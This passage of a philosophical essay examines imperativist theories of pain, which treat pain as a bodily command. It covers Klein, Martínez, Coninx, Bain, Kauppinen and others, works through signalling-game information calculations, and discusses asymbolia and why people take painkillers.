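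Tumulty's other objection is about organs that people can't control. A kidney stone is agonising, but nobody can decide to stop using a kidney, so a ban on using it would forbid nothing. The protective command is meant to answer this objection. Coninx (2020), in *Pain Experiences and Their Link to Action*, quotes Klein's reply that "one can still protect a body part over which one has no voluntary control". That is true of kidneys, since a boxer can shield them from punches, but it is harder to see how anyone could protect a kidney from a stone already inside it.

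Klein can also say that some commands are impossible to obey, as he does about pain in a missing hand, which commands a person to protect a hand they don't have. People can know that an order is impossible and still feel driven to try to obey it, which his friends who served in the army describe as one of the worst parts of boot camp. He thinks this may partly explain the particular misery of chronic pain.

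Klein argues that headaches and cancer pain still have an intelligible command. A headache, for example, commands a person to protect their head, even if protecting it does no good. He also argues that these pains can be useless without the whole pain system being useless. Descartes made a similar point in the *Meditations*, that even the best possible system would sometimes go wrong, and an evolved system is bound to be messy. Klein suggests that a brief shortage of blood may usefully cause pain in hard-working muscles, and that the receptors that cause this pain also exist in the head, where they are less useful.

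Fulkerson finds some of these commands contrived. Klein suggests that the pain of childbirth might command something like protecting the uterus, but that isn't what a woman in labour most obviously feels driven to do. If a theorist can always find a command that fits a pain, finding one is weak evidence that the pain contains it.

### Nettles, spiders and cramps

Coninx turns these doubts into a general argument. If a certain kind of command makes an experience a pain, then every pain must have that kind of command and no other experience can. Klein identifies the command by the protective action that pain exists to bring about. Coninx therefore looks for an action that is necessary and sufficient for pain, and concludes that there isn't one.

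She argues against sufficiency by comparing pain with fear and disgust. A woman who feels a nettle sting her hand pulls it away, protecting it from harm. A woman who is afraid of a dangerous spider on her hand does the same. Someone with sunburnt arms avoids letting anything touch them, and so does someone with bare arms who is disgusted by a filthy public toilet. If the action determines the command, fear and disgust contain the same commands as pain.

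Klein accepts that some emotions are commands. He could say that fear commands the woman to get away from the spider, while pain commands her to do something with her hand. Coninx replies that the sting could equally be a command to get away from the nettle, so Klein's own method gives him no reason to treat the two differently. Klein's emphasis on recovery may offer a better reply. Fear has no further use once the spider has gone, but a sprained or burnt part needs protection for days. Bolles and Fanselow distinguished fear from pain in much the same way. This separates the hiker's sprain from fear, but it is less helpful for separating fear from the sting of a nettle or a pinprick that is over in a second.

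Coninx's case against necessity is stronger. On Klein's account, a cramp in the thigh commands a runner to stop tensing the muscle. A cramp in the bowel should then command a person to stop tensing the bowel, which nobody can do at will. Instead, people curl up, rub their stomachs or hold something warm against them. Babies scream, which brings someone to help. People with migraine lie still in the dark, while those with cluster headaches, which are attacks of severe pain, tend to become restless. Many people massage their temples, the opposite of keeping pressure off a sore part. These responses seem useful, so Klein can't dismiss the pains as misfires. The pains are also very common, and Klein himself thinks that pain is too burdensome for the body to produce false alarms often.

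He could allow different commands for different pains, such as "Warm your stomach!" for a cramp. But then two pains with the same cramping quality would command different actions, and some commands would not concern the part that hurts, so his explanation of quality and location would fail. Martínez's schema covers these cases more easily, since warming the stomach and taking a painkiller are both ways of seeing to it that a disturbance ends. Coninx objects that the schema doesn't specify an action. The hiker would have to work out that she should sit down, whereas imperativists wanted to explain why she sits down without thinking.

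Coninx limits her conclusion to arguments from biological function and leaves open arguments based on how pain feels or on the nervous system. An imperativist could therefore still hold that every pain contains some command, without claiming that all pains contain the same one. The pain of the hiker's sprain could then contain a command to keep her weight off the ankle, but that command would no longer be what makes it a pain.

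## Whether pain signals carry more command than description

Coninx leaves open whether pains contain commands at all. Martínez and Klein argue that pain signals carry more command than description, using a mathematical model of signalling that doesn't depend on how pain feels.

### Senders and receivers

The philosopher David Lewis introduced the model in 1969. *Content in Simple Signalling Systems* (Shea, Godfrey-Smith and Cao, 2017) explains it as a game between two players. The sender observes the state of the world but can respond only by sending a signal. The receiver, who sees only that signal, then chooses an act. The outcome for each player depends on how well the act fits the state. The sender needs a rule for which signal to send in each state, and the receiver needs a rule for how to respond to each signal.

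Huttegger (2007), in *Evolutionary Explanations of Indicatives and Imperatives*, works through the smallest version of the signalling game, which has two equally likely states, two signals and two acts. A different act is right in each state, and both players earn 1 if the receiver chooses the right act and 0 otherwise. If the sender uses a different signal for each state and the receiver responds correctly, they always earn 1. Either signal can stand for either state, as long as both players use the same code. If the receiver reverses the code, both earn nothing, and if either player ignores what they observe, both earn ½ on average.

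Lewis assumed that both players were rational, knew the rules of the game, and knew that the other player knew them too. Brian Skyrms later replaced their reasoning with natural selection or simple learning, in which more successful rules become more common. In the smallest game, an evolving population almost always ends up with a working code. With more signals, or with one state more likely than the other, it can get stuck with a poor code or none. Neither player has to understand anything, so the model can apply to bacteria, and perhaps to parts of a single body.

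### Leopards and snakes

This simple game doesn't distinguish commands from descriptions. Once a code is working, each signal goes with one state and one act, so a signal could equally mean "there is a leopard" or "climb a tree". Lewis suggested that the difference depends on who has to deliberate. A signal is indicative if the sender only reports and the receiver has to work out what to do, and imperative if the sender assesses the situation and the receiver just acts.

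Huttegger applies this to the alarm calls of vervet monkeys. The monkeys usually run straight up a tree when they hear the leopard call, so it is more like a command. The snake call is more like a description, because they stand on two legs and look around before deciding what to do. California ground squirrels seem to have one call for birds of prey and another for predators on the ground, but they sometimes use the ground-predator call for a bird that is still far away, or the bird call for a ground predator that is already close. Huttegger suggests that the bird call is a command for emergencies and the ground-predator call is a description for slower threats.

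Lewis's test is limited because, as *The Information in Emotion Communication* (2020) points out, it gives every signal in a system the same status. It would be better to treat the difference between command and description as a matter of degree, as Martínez and Klein do when they call pain signals "predominantly" imperative.

### Many injuries and one response

Most earlier work on signalling games was about communication between organisms. Martínez and Klein argue that the games should apply equally well to signals within one organism, and they model pain as such a signal.

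They count a signal as imperative if very different states produce it but the best response to all of them is much the same, and as indicative if a fairly uniform state produces it but the best response varies with the circumstances. Many things can make skin itch, for example, and Klein thinks all they have in common is that scratching helps. Pain also has varied causes, such as the heat of a nearby fire, hard exercise or a sprain that is still healing. He thinks the right response in each case is to protect the part that hurts.

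Martínez and Barlassina (2026), in *The informational profile of valence*, turn this into a general principle, which they credit to the 2016 paper and to earlier work by Kevin Zollman. A mental state is imperative if it carries more information about behaviour than about the world, and indicative if it carries more about the world. If it carries the same amount about both, it is a mixture, which the philosopher Ruth Millikan calls a "pushmi-pullyu" state. Seeing a tree reduces a person's uncertainty about what is in front of them but indicates little about what they will do next. A motor program, the set of instructions for moving a hand in a particular way, carries a lot of information about what the person will do but little about what is in front of them.

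### Two bits about a foot

A small example shows how to calculate this. It is only an illustration, with invented numbers, and is not Martínez and Klein's own model.

Suppose a hiker's foot is equally likely to be sprained, burnt, fractured or healthy. She should guard it in the first three states and keep walking in the fourth. She scores 1 for the right act and 0 for the wrong one. A nerve signal is on if the foot is injured and off if it is healthy. Without the signal, she would do best to guard the foot all the time, which would score 0.75 on average. With the signal, she can always score 1.

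One bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss, so four equally likely states amount to log₂ 4 = 2 bits. When the signal is off, no uncertainty about the foot remains. When it is on, which happens three-quarters of the time, three equally likely injuries remain, and their uncertainty is log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits. On average, the signal therefore removes:

2 − (0.75 × log₂ 3) ≈ 2 − 1.19 = 0.81 bits about the state

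Before the signal, there is a 75% chance that she should guard the foot and a 25% chance that she should walk on. The uncertainty about the act is:

(0.75 × log₂ 4/3) + (0.25 × log₂ 4) ≈ 0.31 + 0.50 = 0.81 bits

The signal removes all of this, because she guards the foot whenever the signal is on and walks whenever it is off. She still knows little about what is wrong, even though she knows exactly what to do.

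On average, the signal removes 0.81 bits of uncertainty about the foot and the same amount about the act. This average is the signal's mutual information with the state or the act, which is the measure Martínez and Barlassina use. By their principle, the signal is therefore half command and half description. It is mainly a command only if we compare the shares of uncertainty it removes, which are 41% for the foot and 100% for the act.

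The tie reflects a general limit. No signal can remove more uncertainty about anything than there was about the signal itself. If the state of the foot completely determines the signal, the signal already carries this maximum about the foot, so it can't carry more about the act. It can carry more information about the act than about the foot only if something besides the foot influences it.

Martínez and Barlassina expect this of pain. They think an imperative state combines information from the senses with other information, such as the creature's goals. Similarly, hunger suppressed inflammatory pain in Betley's mice. Suppose the hiker is hungry half the time, and hunger keeps the signal off so that she goes on looking for food. The signal is now on three-eighths of the time and carries 0.95 bits about what she does, but only 0.20 bits about her foot, because she may be either healthy or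 hungry when it is off. So pain is more like a command if other needs can mask it.

### How to count injuries and acts

The result also depends on how finely we divide the states and the acts. The hiker could guard her foot by sitting, hopping or using crutches. If she is equally likely to do any of these, there are four equally likely acts instead of two, and the signal no longer has an advantage as a command.

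| Version of the example | Removed about the foot | Removed about the act |
|---|---|---|
| Four states, two acts | 0.81 of 2 bits (41%) | 0.81 of 0.81 bits (100%) |
| Three ways of guarding the foot | 0.81 of 2 bits (41%) | 0.81 of 2 bits (41%) |
| All injuries count as one state | 0.81 of 0.81 bits (100%) | 0.81 of 0.81 bits (100%) |
| Hunger keeps the signal off half the time | 0.20 of 2 bits (10%) | 0.95 of 0.95 bits (100%) |

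An imperativist can reply that sitting, hopping and using crutches count as one act because they bring the same benefit, but by the same reasoning a sprain, a burn and a fracture should count as one state because they call for the same act. The signal would then describe that state perfectly, as something like "this foot is damaged". Shea and colleagues' own account of content supports this reading. They define a signal's "functional content" by the states that help to keep the code in use, so the content here would be "sprained, burnt or fractured".

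Klein thinks philosophers cheat when they say pain represents a "disturbance", because they group pain's causes only by how we should respond to them. This objection is fair for sore muscles and a hand near a fire, which have little else in common, but it is less convincing for a burn and a fracture, which are both tissue damage.

The acts are also less uniform than the example assumes. Coninx pointed out that people with migraine lie still while people with cluster headaches are restless, so we can't reliably predict what someone will do just from knowing that their head hurts. Imperativists can call both responses "protecting the head", but Klein objects to the same kind of grouping when his opponents use it.

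Evaluativists, who think an unpleasant pain represents a bodily condition as bad, could say that the test is unfair because it was designed for plain descriptions. Martínez and Barlassina answer that evaluativists classify evaluations as indicative, so the same test should apply. They add that, as far as they know, nobody has explained what gives a state evaluative content in particular. But an evaluativist can accept the test and still object to how Martínez and Barlassina count states. If the states are "bad for the foot" and "fine for the foot", the signal removes all uncertainty about which one holds.

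Another worry is that the amount of information a signal carries depends on what the receiver already knows. If the hiker watched her foot twist, she may learn nothing new about it from the pain. Martínez and Barlassina reply that the relevant information is what is available to the mechanism that uses the signal, which need not include everything the person knows. Finding out what information that mechanism has would take experiments. Martínez and Barlassina also describe their principle as fallible evidence of a state's content rather than a definition, which is sensible given how much the results change with the way we count.

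### Commands without descriptions

Something can carry information about behaviour without being a command. A yawn is good evidence that someone will soon go to bed, but it is not an order to sleep. Shea and colleagues make a related point about descriptions. If a receiver responded to every signal with the worst possible act, the signals would carry as much information about the world as before, but the system would be useless. A theory of content therefore has to consider what a signal is for.

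Millikan's 1984 theory derives the content of mental commands, which she calls "imperative intentional icons", from their biological functions. Hunger, for example, has the content "Eat!" because its function is to get the creature to eat. Since a signal may have a long chain of effects, she takes its content from the last effect it is supposed to produce. Martínez (2021), in *Imperative Transparency*, uses this to argue that pain is a command to deal with a threat to the body rather than to get rid of the pain, because getting rid of the pain would have helped our ancestors survive only when it also helped the body.

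Nicholas Shea's 2018 theory distinguishes indicative from imperative content by the direction of explanation. Something in the world explains why an indicative state occurs, while an imperative state, which he calls a "directive representation", explains why something then happens. Both theories allow a state to direct action without describing anything, so Klein's idea of a pain that is purely a command is coherent. But they don't show that pain is purely a command, since a signal can have both kinds of content, as pushmi-pullyu states do.

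### Motor programs, adrenaline and thermostats

None of these theories mentions feeling. Martínez and Barlassina's example of a state with imperative content is a motor program, and hardly anyone would say they feel the program that moves their hand, even though they can feel the hand move.

Under their second test, a state is more imperative the closer it comes to producing behaviour. By this test, the signal that leaves the spinal cord and pulls a hand off a hot pan is more of a command than the pain is, because the movement follows it directly. Yet the withdrawal reflex still works in anaesthetised animals.

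Hormones also pass the first test. A near miss in traffic, an argument or low blood sugar can each trigger the release of adrenaline, which raises the heart rate whatever the cause. A thermostat switches on the boiler whether the weather or an open window has made the house cold. Requiring the signal to have a function would not obviously exclude either one, because adrenaline evolved to prepare the body for action and engineers designed the thermostat to control the heating. If signals like these can be commands, then imperative content alone does not make a signal felt.

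This means that imperativism could explain why pain feels the way it does without explaining why it feels like anything. That doesn't refute Martínez and Klein, who set out to show what pain's content is. Intentionalism is only about how experiences feel, so an intentionalist can say that adrenaline has imperative content but is not an experience. Theories on which pain describes damage have the same gap, since the body also registers many things that nobody feels, such as changes in blood pressure.

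### What would make a command felt

Imperativists could add that only commands to the whole creature are felt. Martínez, in *Grahek-Style Imperativism*, stresses that the person hurts, not just some system inside them. This would exclude the reflex, which controls a limb, and adrenaline, which acts on organs. Imperativists would then have to explain what makes a command one to the whole creature, without just saying that the creature is conscious of it.

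They could also appeal to how much information goes into the command. Martínez holds that pain processing starts with nociception, which is mostly indicative, and becomes imperative as the brain combines this with information about the creature's situation and goals. He links the unpleasantness of pain to this later stage. But a motor program comes later still and can draw on the same information, so a command needs more than this to be felt.

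A third possibility is that a command is felt when the rest of the mind can't ignore it. Burgess (2026), in *Pains You Can’t Ignore*, treats a pain's intensity as the degree to which it demands involuntary attention. Burgess explains this with global workspace theory, which holds that a state becomes conscious when the brain makes it available to many processes at once, such as memory, speech and planning. An imperativist could say that pain is a command that reaches this workspace and that the reflex is a command that doesn't. But on that view a description in the workspace would be felt too, so access to the workspace would explain why people feel pain, and the command would explain only what pain makes them do.

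## Whether a command can explain why pain hurts

A father sends his five-year-old to bed, and she orders him to go to bed without dinner. He understands the order but has no urge to obey it, and hearing it doesn't hurt. Bain uses an example like this against imperativism. If people can hear an order with complete indifference, calling a pain an order doesn't explain why it feels bad.

### Laughing at a pinprick

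People with pain asymbolia, which usually follows a stroke, seem to treat their own pain much as the father treats his daughter. When doctors prick or burn them, these patients say that they are in pain but that it isn't unpleasant, and they often smile or laugh. They don't seem to be hiding distress, because they show no sign of suppressing an urge to pull away or grimace. They had ordinary pain before they developed the condition, so they presumably know what the word "pain" means, but some are unsure whether it still describes what they feel. Bain quotes one who said, "It hurts indeed, but I don't really know what that is."

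The philosopher Nikola Grahek accepted that these patients feel pain. In *Feeling Pain and Being in Pain*, he concluded that the bare sensation of pain is "blunt, fleshless, inert" and can't by itself move anyone to act. On his account, the sensory areas of the patients' brains still register the location and strength of a pinprick, but the stroke has cut those areas off from the limbic system, which normally gives pain its emotional significance. He also argued that the sensation can't represent damage to the body, since a patient who was aware of damage would do something about it.

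Klein replied that people can be aware of damage without caring about it. Martínez, in *Grahek-Style Imperativism*, compares this to getting a text message about the theft of a stranger's bicycle. In asymbolia the damage is to the patient's own body, and Klein thinks something has gone wrong with the patient's attitude to it. On his account, the patients still feel pain but no longer care about their bodies, so the body's commands have no authority over them. This fits the fact that they also don't try to avoid threats to their bodies.

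Martínez thinks Klein's explanation is incomplete, because something can be disruptive even if nobody cares what it means. Hundreds of messages about stolen bicycles would be a nuisance, and a song stuck in someone's head makes it hard to work, whatever the words are. An asymbolic patient's pain should be at least as distracting as the song, yet patients seem to ignore it without effort. This is a good objection if they really do ignore it, but Martínez doesn't cite any measurements of how well patients perform a task while in pain. The primary-task paradigm could provide them.

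In Martínez's version of Grahek's account, pain processing starts as a description of damage and becomes a command to deal with it in the limbic system. If a stroke destroys this part of the brain or cuts it off, the patient is still aware of something like damage but never receives the command. On Klein's account, the patient receives the command and disregards it. Because Martínez's patient has no command that could take priority over other goals, he can explain why the pain doesn't interrupt the patient as well as why it doesn't distress them. He cites a 2000 review in which Donald Price argued that the brain processes the sensory side of pain first, and that unpleasantness comes from combining this with other information. Martínez describes his account as a sketch and leaves open how to think about chronic pain in someone with asymbolia.

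### Pains that don't hurt

Klein has a more radical answer to the problem of the indifferent father. In *Pain vs Suffering*, on The Brains Blog, he agrees that commands aren't intrinsically bad and concludes that pain doesn't have to hurt. He calls the hurting "suffering" and regards it as a response to pain rather than part of it.

One of his arguments is that pain and suffering motivate people to do different things. The pain in a sprained ankle motivates a runner to protect the ankle, while suffering motivates her to get rid of the pain, perhaps by taking morphine so she can keep running, even though running will make the ankle worse.

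Klein also argues that pain and suffering can each occur without the other. People can be painfully lonely or hungry without being in pain. As an example of pain without suffering, he quotes the philosopher R. M. Hare, who thought most people could draw a needle gently across their skin and truthfully say that they felt pain but didn't dislike it. Klein's own example is a slight pain from sitting too long. He shifts in his chair and the pain goes away, so it has moved him to act without obviously making him suffer. Mild hunger gets people to eat in the same way.

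Seamus Barker, a reader of the post, objected that a sensation as faint as Hare's is too weak to command anything and isn't a pain at all. He thought pain motivates people only once it becomes suffering. The chair example is a good reply to this. But Fulkerson points out that pain and hurting could both be parts of an ordinary pain even if they can vary independently. He also thinks hurting provides much of the motivation. When a bee stings him, nearly all his first reactions are to how bad it feels, and if it didn't feel bad he wouldn't know what to do, except perhaps pull out the stinger. The chair example shows that a pain can move someone without hurting much, but it is harder to believe that a severe burn would be just as compelling if it didn't hurt.

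Klein seems to give two views of what this hurt is in his 2015 book, *What the Body Commands*. On one page he writes, "I have no theory of suffering." Much later, he describes unpleasantness as "constituted by a second-order imperative directed toward the first-order sensation", that is, a command not to have the pain. Critics often treat this command as his theory, but according to Fulkerson, Klein suggests accounts of why pains hurt in the later part of the book without explicitly endorsing one. In the Brains Blog post, Klein likewise says only that a second-order command "might be a useful model" of suffering. He adds that the model's plausibility depends on how evaluative feeling bad is, because a second-order command is no more evaluative than any other command.

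The two passages are therefore compatible. Klein has a theory of pain, and the second-order command is a separate suggestion about why pain hurts. If the suggestion is wrong, his theory can still be true, but it doesn't explain why pain hurts.

### Four commands for a toothache

Other imperativists do want to explain why pain hurts, but they disagree about what an unpleasant pain commands. Martínez's *Pains as Reasons* gives the example of Iris, a student with a terrible toothache. It is late at night, she has a dentist appointment early in the morning, and she would like to study or sleep until then.

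Martínez thinks a toothache hurts because it commands the person who has it to deal with the damage in the tooth. Luca Barlassina and Max Hayward proposed in 2019 that an unpleasant experience commands the person to reduce that experience itself. In *Relational Imperativism About Affective Valence*, Kauppinen (2020) proposes that the experience combines a description with a command, backed by something the person already cares about. His theory also covers emotions and moods.

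| Version | What Iris's toothache commands | Target of the command |
|---|---|---|
| First-order | See to it that this damage does not exist! | Her tooth |
| Second-order | Don't have this sensation! | The pain, which is a separate state from the command |
| Reflexive | Less of this experience! | The experience that contains the command |
| Relational | Your tooth is damaged. See to it that it isn't, by protecting it! | Her tooth, because she cares about her body |

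Barlassina and Hayward argue that a command about the body isn't enough to make an experience unpleasant. Mild thirst, for example, commands people to drink but doesn't feel bad. They add that depression feels bad even though the depressed person has lost all urges to change anything in the world. Kauppinen answers that mild thirst is mildly unpleasant, which is easy to accept. He also suggests that depression may represent everything a person does as pointless and command them to stop, which is harder to accept.

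Barlassina and Hayward also reject the second-order version. They find it implausible that a neutral sensation would become unpleasant because another state commands Iris to get rid of it, and equally implausible that this other state would be the unpleasant one. Their own version needs only one state, and they support it by introspection, claiming that "when we experience pain, our first motivation is to get rid of the pain". On their view, Iris would look after her tooth to make the toothache stop.

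Martínez replies in *Imperative Transparency* that this is like thinking that an experience of something blue must itself be blue. When people try to examine their experience of a tree, they find only features of the tree, and he thinks that when they examine a pain, they similarly find only a body part and a pressure to do something about it. He also doubts that evolution would produce a state whose purpose is to end itself. He compares such a state to a deliberately useless machine that Claude Shannon built from an idea of Marvin Minsky's, which switched itself off whenever someone switched it on. Barlassina and Hayward say that reflexive commands are useful because unpleasant feelings are useful and depend on them. But someone who thinks that unpleasant feelings depend on another kind of command could use the same argument, so it doesn't favour reflexive commands.

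Kauppinen tests the reflexive version on other emotions. If fear of a bear were fundamentally a command to have less fear, a hiker with a fast-acting pill for fear should take it instead of running whenever the pill would reduce the fear more. Grieving people want the dead person back, not a drug that removes grief. These examples are convincing for fear and grief but less so for pain, because people with toothache very often do want a drug.

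In Kauppinen's version, the command has authority over Iris because it serves a concern she already has, so she hears it more as an order from her boss than as a request from a passer-by. On his account, patients with asymbolia still feel pain, but they have stopped caring about their bodies, so the command has lost its authority and the pain is no longer unpleasant. Agonising hunger also commands people to get more of something, yet on his account it feels bad because it represents a lack of food and commands them to end that lack.

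Barlassina and Martínez's joint 2026 argument about information doesn't settle this dispute between them, because looking after a tooth and taking a painkiller are both behaviour. A state that carries a lot of information about what someone will do could be a command to do either.

### What Bain thinks commands can't do

Bain raised two kinds of objection in 2011. One is to Klein's claim that a pain is nothing but a command. If that were true, nobody could have a pain without being moved by it, or have the unpleasant, motivating part without the pain.

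Some apparent examples of pain without unpleasantness are weak. Patients who take morphine for chronic pain sometimes say that the pain is still there but no longer bothers them. But they still flinch when someone pricks them with a pin, so the drug may have removed only their anxiety and low spirits about the pain. Masochists may find the pain unpleasant but enjoy something else about the situation more. Bain thinks asymbolia is harder to explain away, because patients with the condition flatly deny that their pain is unpleasant and have no obvious pleasure that could outweigh it.

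In 1999, Markus Ploner and colleagues described the opposite case, a man who could no longer feel ordinary pain on one side of his body after a stroke. When they stimulated that side with a strength that was painful on his unaffected side, he said the feeling was "clearly unpleasant" and wanted to avoid it. But he denied that it was even slightly painful, rejected words such as "burning", and could say only that it was somewhere between his fingertips and his shoulder.

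Bain concludes that ordinary pain includes a neutral experience as well as whatever makes it unpleasant. The neutral experience could also explain a pain's location and quality, which Klein's command theory explains badly. Bain acknowledges that one patient is not much evidence, but the conclusion is plausible. Most imperativists can accept it, because Hall, Martínez and Kauppinen all think that pain both describes the body and commands something.

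Bain's other objection, which applies to all of them, is that the idea of a command doesn't explain anything about how pain feels or motivates. Commands can cause urges, but they aren't urges themselves, as the father at dinner shows. An imperativist could insist that the body's commands, unlike ordinary ones, do consist in urges. Bain replies that the comparison with ordinary commands then explains nothing. It would be like explaining why tiny particles jitter in water by imagining abstract objects punching a balloon, and then adding that abstract objects can punch if they are small enough.

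He makes the same point about unpleasantness. Someone may feel humiliated when an officer shouts an order at them, but the humiliation is an effect of the order. Imperativists need the order itself to feel bad, which no ordinary order does.

A command also seems to give people the wrong reason to act. Suppose a light caress on the back of a woman's hand causes her agony, and she knows that the caress is harmless and that her pain system is malfunctioning. The system's commands no longer deserve to be obeyed, just as an adviser's wouldn't if she knew he was always wrong. But the pain still gives her an excellent reason to pull her hand away.

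Bain doubts that imperativists can explain why some pains hurt more than others. If a worse pain warns of worse injury, a person who knows the warning is false should have no more reason to avoid that pain than a milder one, yet they do. If a worse pain just demands more attention, attention explains the difference and the command is unnecessary. Burgess's 2026 account treats the intensity of a pain as its demand for involuntary attention, so it seems open to this second criticism if it is combined with imperativism.

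### Weighing the toothache

Martínez answers the objection about urges by relying less on the comparison with spoken orders. In his model, each of Iris's desires, intentions and sensations ranks the ways the night might go. Her mind combines these rankings into one plan, giving each of them a weight between 0 and 1. The best plan is the ranking S with the smallest total disagreement:

D(S) = Σ wᵢ × K(Rᵢ, S)

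Rᵢ is the ranking that comes from one of her states, wᵢ is its weight, and K is the number of pairs of outcomes that the two rankings put in opposite orders.

Suppose that Iris can look after her tooth, study or sleep. Her toothache puts looking after the tooth above the other two, her study plan puts studying first, and her sleepiness puts sleep first. If we give these invented weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the ranking with the lowest total penalty is tooth, study, sleep. It conflicts with her study plan once, for a penalty of 0.3, and with her sleepiness twice, for a penalty of 0.2 each time, so the total is 0.7. The ranking study, tooth, sleep would total 0.9.

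Iris can lower the weight of studying by deciding to care less about it. According to Martínez, she has very little control over the weight of the toothache, because people's nervous systems allow them only a narrow range. This is how pain can motivate babies and animals, who have no beliefs about anyone's authority.

The model is a reasonable reply to the objection about urges, since a ranking with a large, nearly fixed weight does roughly what an urge does. It also comes close to describing priority. But it doesn't explain why a large weight should hurt, since a railway could use the same formula to decide which train goes first without producing any pain.

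Kauppinen offers an explanation of intensity that doesn't refer to attention. He suggests that one command is more forceful than another if people must sacrifice more to obey it. He compares "Hold the line at any cost!" with an order to hold the line even if some soldiers die, but not if nearly all of them would. Both orders rank holding the line with a few deaths first, but the first order ranks holding the line with everyone dead above a safe retreat, and the second ranks it below. Similarly, a severe toothache might command Iris to give up the whole night's study, and a mild one only five minutes of it. Klein and Martínez had explained intensity by how pains rank other commands against their own. Kauppinen thinks this is too complicated for the experiences of very simple creatures, though comparing sacrifices isn't entirely simple either.

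Kauppinen also thinks commands tend to change how things appear, so that the commanded action seems reasonable from the creature's own point of view. When a soldier accepts an order to load a gun, the gun starts to look like something to be loaded, just as an antelope that fears a lion sees the lion as something to flee from.

None of this directly answers Bain's question about why a command should feel bad. Kauppinen admits that some people find it hard to believe that commands could explain this, while others think they obviously could, and he doesn't know how to settle the matter by introspection. So he relies mostly on how well commands explain what unpleasant experiences make people do.

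### Bad news about a tooth

Evaluativists think imperativists appeal to the wrong kind of content to explain why pain is unpleasant. According to *Why Take Painkillers?* (Bain 2017), Iris is in pain because her experience represents damage in her tooth, and the pain is unpleasant because the experience also represents that damage, rather than the pain itself, as bad for her.

This view is attractive partly because it treats pain as a kind of perception, like seeing or hearing, and needs no authority to issue commands. It explains why protecting the tooth makes sense to Iris, since people have an obvious reason to deal with something that appears bad for them. It can also explain why one toothache feels worse than another, because the worse one may represent the damage as worse. Evaluativists can also borrow Klein's idea about asymbolia and say that damage to their bodies no longer seems bad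 for patients who don't care about those bodies.

Kauppinen thinks this use of asymbolia is a weak point. A person can think, "That's bad for me, but I don't care about it," so a loss of concern shouldn't stop someone from perceiving damage as bad. He also asks what it means to represent something as bad without having any concept of badness, as a baby in pain presumably does. The experience has to do more than usually occur when something bad is happening, because it could do that without making anything appear bad. He suggests that something looks bad to a creature when it looks like something to avoid, even if that means giving up certain other things, and that this appearance comes from a command. If so, evaluativists are right that pain represents bodily damage as bad, and imperativists have explained why it does.

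### Why take a painkiller?

Iris takes a painkiller for her toothache. This seems sensible even though it does nothing for her tooth, and evaluativists have trouble explaining why. If the pain is a report that her tooth is in a bad state, she has stopped the report and left the tooth as it was. King Tigranes did much the same when, according to Plutarch, he beheaded the first messenger to report that his enemy Lucullus was approaching.

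Bain separates two problems. The first is to explain why the unpleasantness is bad for Iris in itself, apart from the damage that causes it and the anxiety that follows. A person who learns that they are seriously ill is in a bad situation, but the belief doesn't obviously make it worse, except through its effects. An account has to explain why experiencing damage as bad should be any different. The second problem is to explain how an experience that is about her tooth can motivate her to do something about the experience.

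He argues that his critics have similar difficulties. Hilla Jacobson, for example, explains unpleasantness by a desire that the damage not exist. The frustration of that desire might explain why the pain is bad for Iris, but a faulty nerve can cause terrible pain in a man's foot when the foot is fine. That pain is still bad for him, even though his desire for the foot to be undamaged isn't frustrated.

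Evaluativists could instead say that pain is bad for people because they want not to be in unpleasant pain. Bain finds this unappealing because a man without that desire could then be in agony without it being bad for him. The same might be true of babies, who may be unable to have desires about their own experiences. According to Kauppinen, Bain also argues that the objection assumes what it is meant to prove. If unpleasantness is bad in itself, and unpleasantness consists in experiencing damage as bad, then experiencing damage as bad is bad in itself. The logic is sound, but it will persuade only people who already accept evaluativism.

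Imperativists who think that pain commands something about the body face the same difficulty, which Kauppinen calls "shooting the officer". The second-order and reflexive versions avoid this difficulty, because on them Iris is obeying a command to get rid of the pain. The other two versions need a longer explanation.

Martínez compares Iris's toothache to spam. She has already booked the dentist and can do nothing more until morning, but the toothache keeps the same command at the top of her list. In the example with the weights, the painkiller reduces the toothache's weight to 0, and the best ranking becomes study, sleep, tooth. He compares her to doctors who switch off a computer system that sends too many warnings, and to smokers who cover the health warnings on their cigarette packets. The agonising caress is also spam, because it keeps commanding the woman to deal with damage that doesn't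 exist.

Barlassina and Hayward object that people often reach for a painkiller before working out whether they can do anything else. Martínez replies that people also avoid unwelcome sights quickly and without thinking. People with a spider phobia spend less time looking at pictures of spiders, but psychologists don't conclude that the sight of a spider commands its own disappearance. He adds that some patients treat pain as a temporary nuisance, while others, often the more anxious ones, try above all to avoid feeling it. If so, getting rid of the pain isn't everyone's first motive.

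Bain thinks this misses what is bad about pain. He describes a dying man, Stan, walking barefoot on a beach and waiting to see the sun disappear. In one version, Stan steps on a sharp stone. It doesn't injure or upset him, but the brief, intense pain draws his attention to his foot and he misses the sunset. In the other version, a rustle in the bushes draws his attention just as strongly, and he misses the sunset without any pain. The interruption is the same, but the version with the stone seems slightly worse for him. Bain also points out that pleasures can rearrange people's priorities, and that a person who cries "I can't stand this" under torture isn't complaining about a change in their priorities.

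Stan's case suggests that an interruption that hurts is worse than an equally strong one that doesn't, and that Martínez has explained why pain is inconvenient but not fully why it is bad. The case depends on the reader's judgement, which is hard to reject, although in real life a pain and a rustle would rarely be equally distracting.

Kauppinen explains why Iris takes a painkiller by adding another state. The toothache commands her to look after her tooth, but she is also displeased about having an unpleasant experience, and this displeasure commands her to end it. The account allows for athletes who feel unpleasant pain in training but don't want it to stop. But the displeasure depends on a general concern to avoid unpleasant experiences, which Kauppinen thinks nearly everyone has. Plausibly, people have this concern because unpleasant experiences feel bad, in which case the displeasure's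 command can't explain why they feel bad.

### Experiences that are already felt

These theories mostly try to explain why some experiences feel bad, and they assume that experiences feel like something. Kauppinen, for example, assumes that there are conscious experiences and asks what makes some of them feel good or bad. Barlassina and Hayward give a formula for what makes "an experience" unpleasant. Bain defines pain as an experience of one's own body from the inside.

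The definition covers only experiences. Shannon's machine has the function of ending its own activity, so in a loose sense it contains the command "Less of this!" But Barlassina and Hayward don't have to say that the machine suffers, because nothing in it is an experience. On their account, then, a reflexive command makes a state unpleasant only if something else has already made it felt.

Martínez, more ambitiously, hopes to explain how brain activity gives rise to content, and then how content gives rise to experience. Asymbolia limits how much of the second step commands can explain. By his own account, a stroke can remove the command while the patient still feels the pinprick, so the command can't be what makes the pinprick felt. Klein thinks the command is still there but has lost its authority. On both accounts, the patients feel a pain that has little or no power to override what they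 are doing. They can still pay some attention to it, because they can describe it when a doctor asks.

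## Priority signals in reflexes, computers and artificial agents

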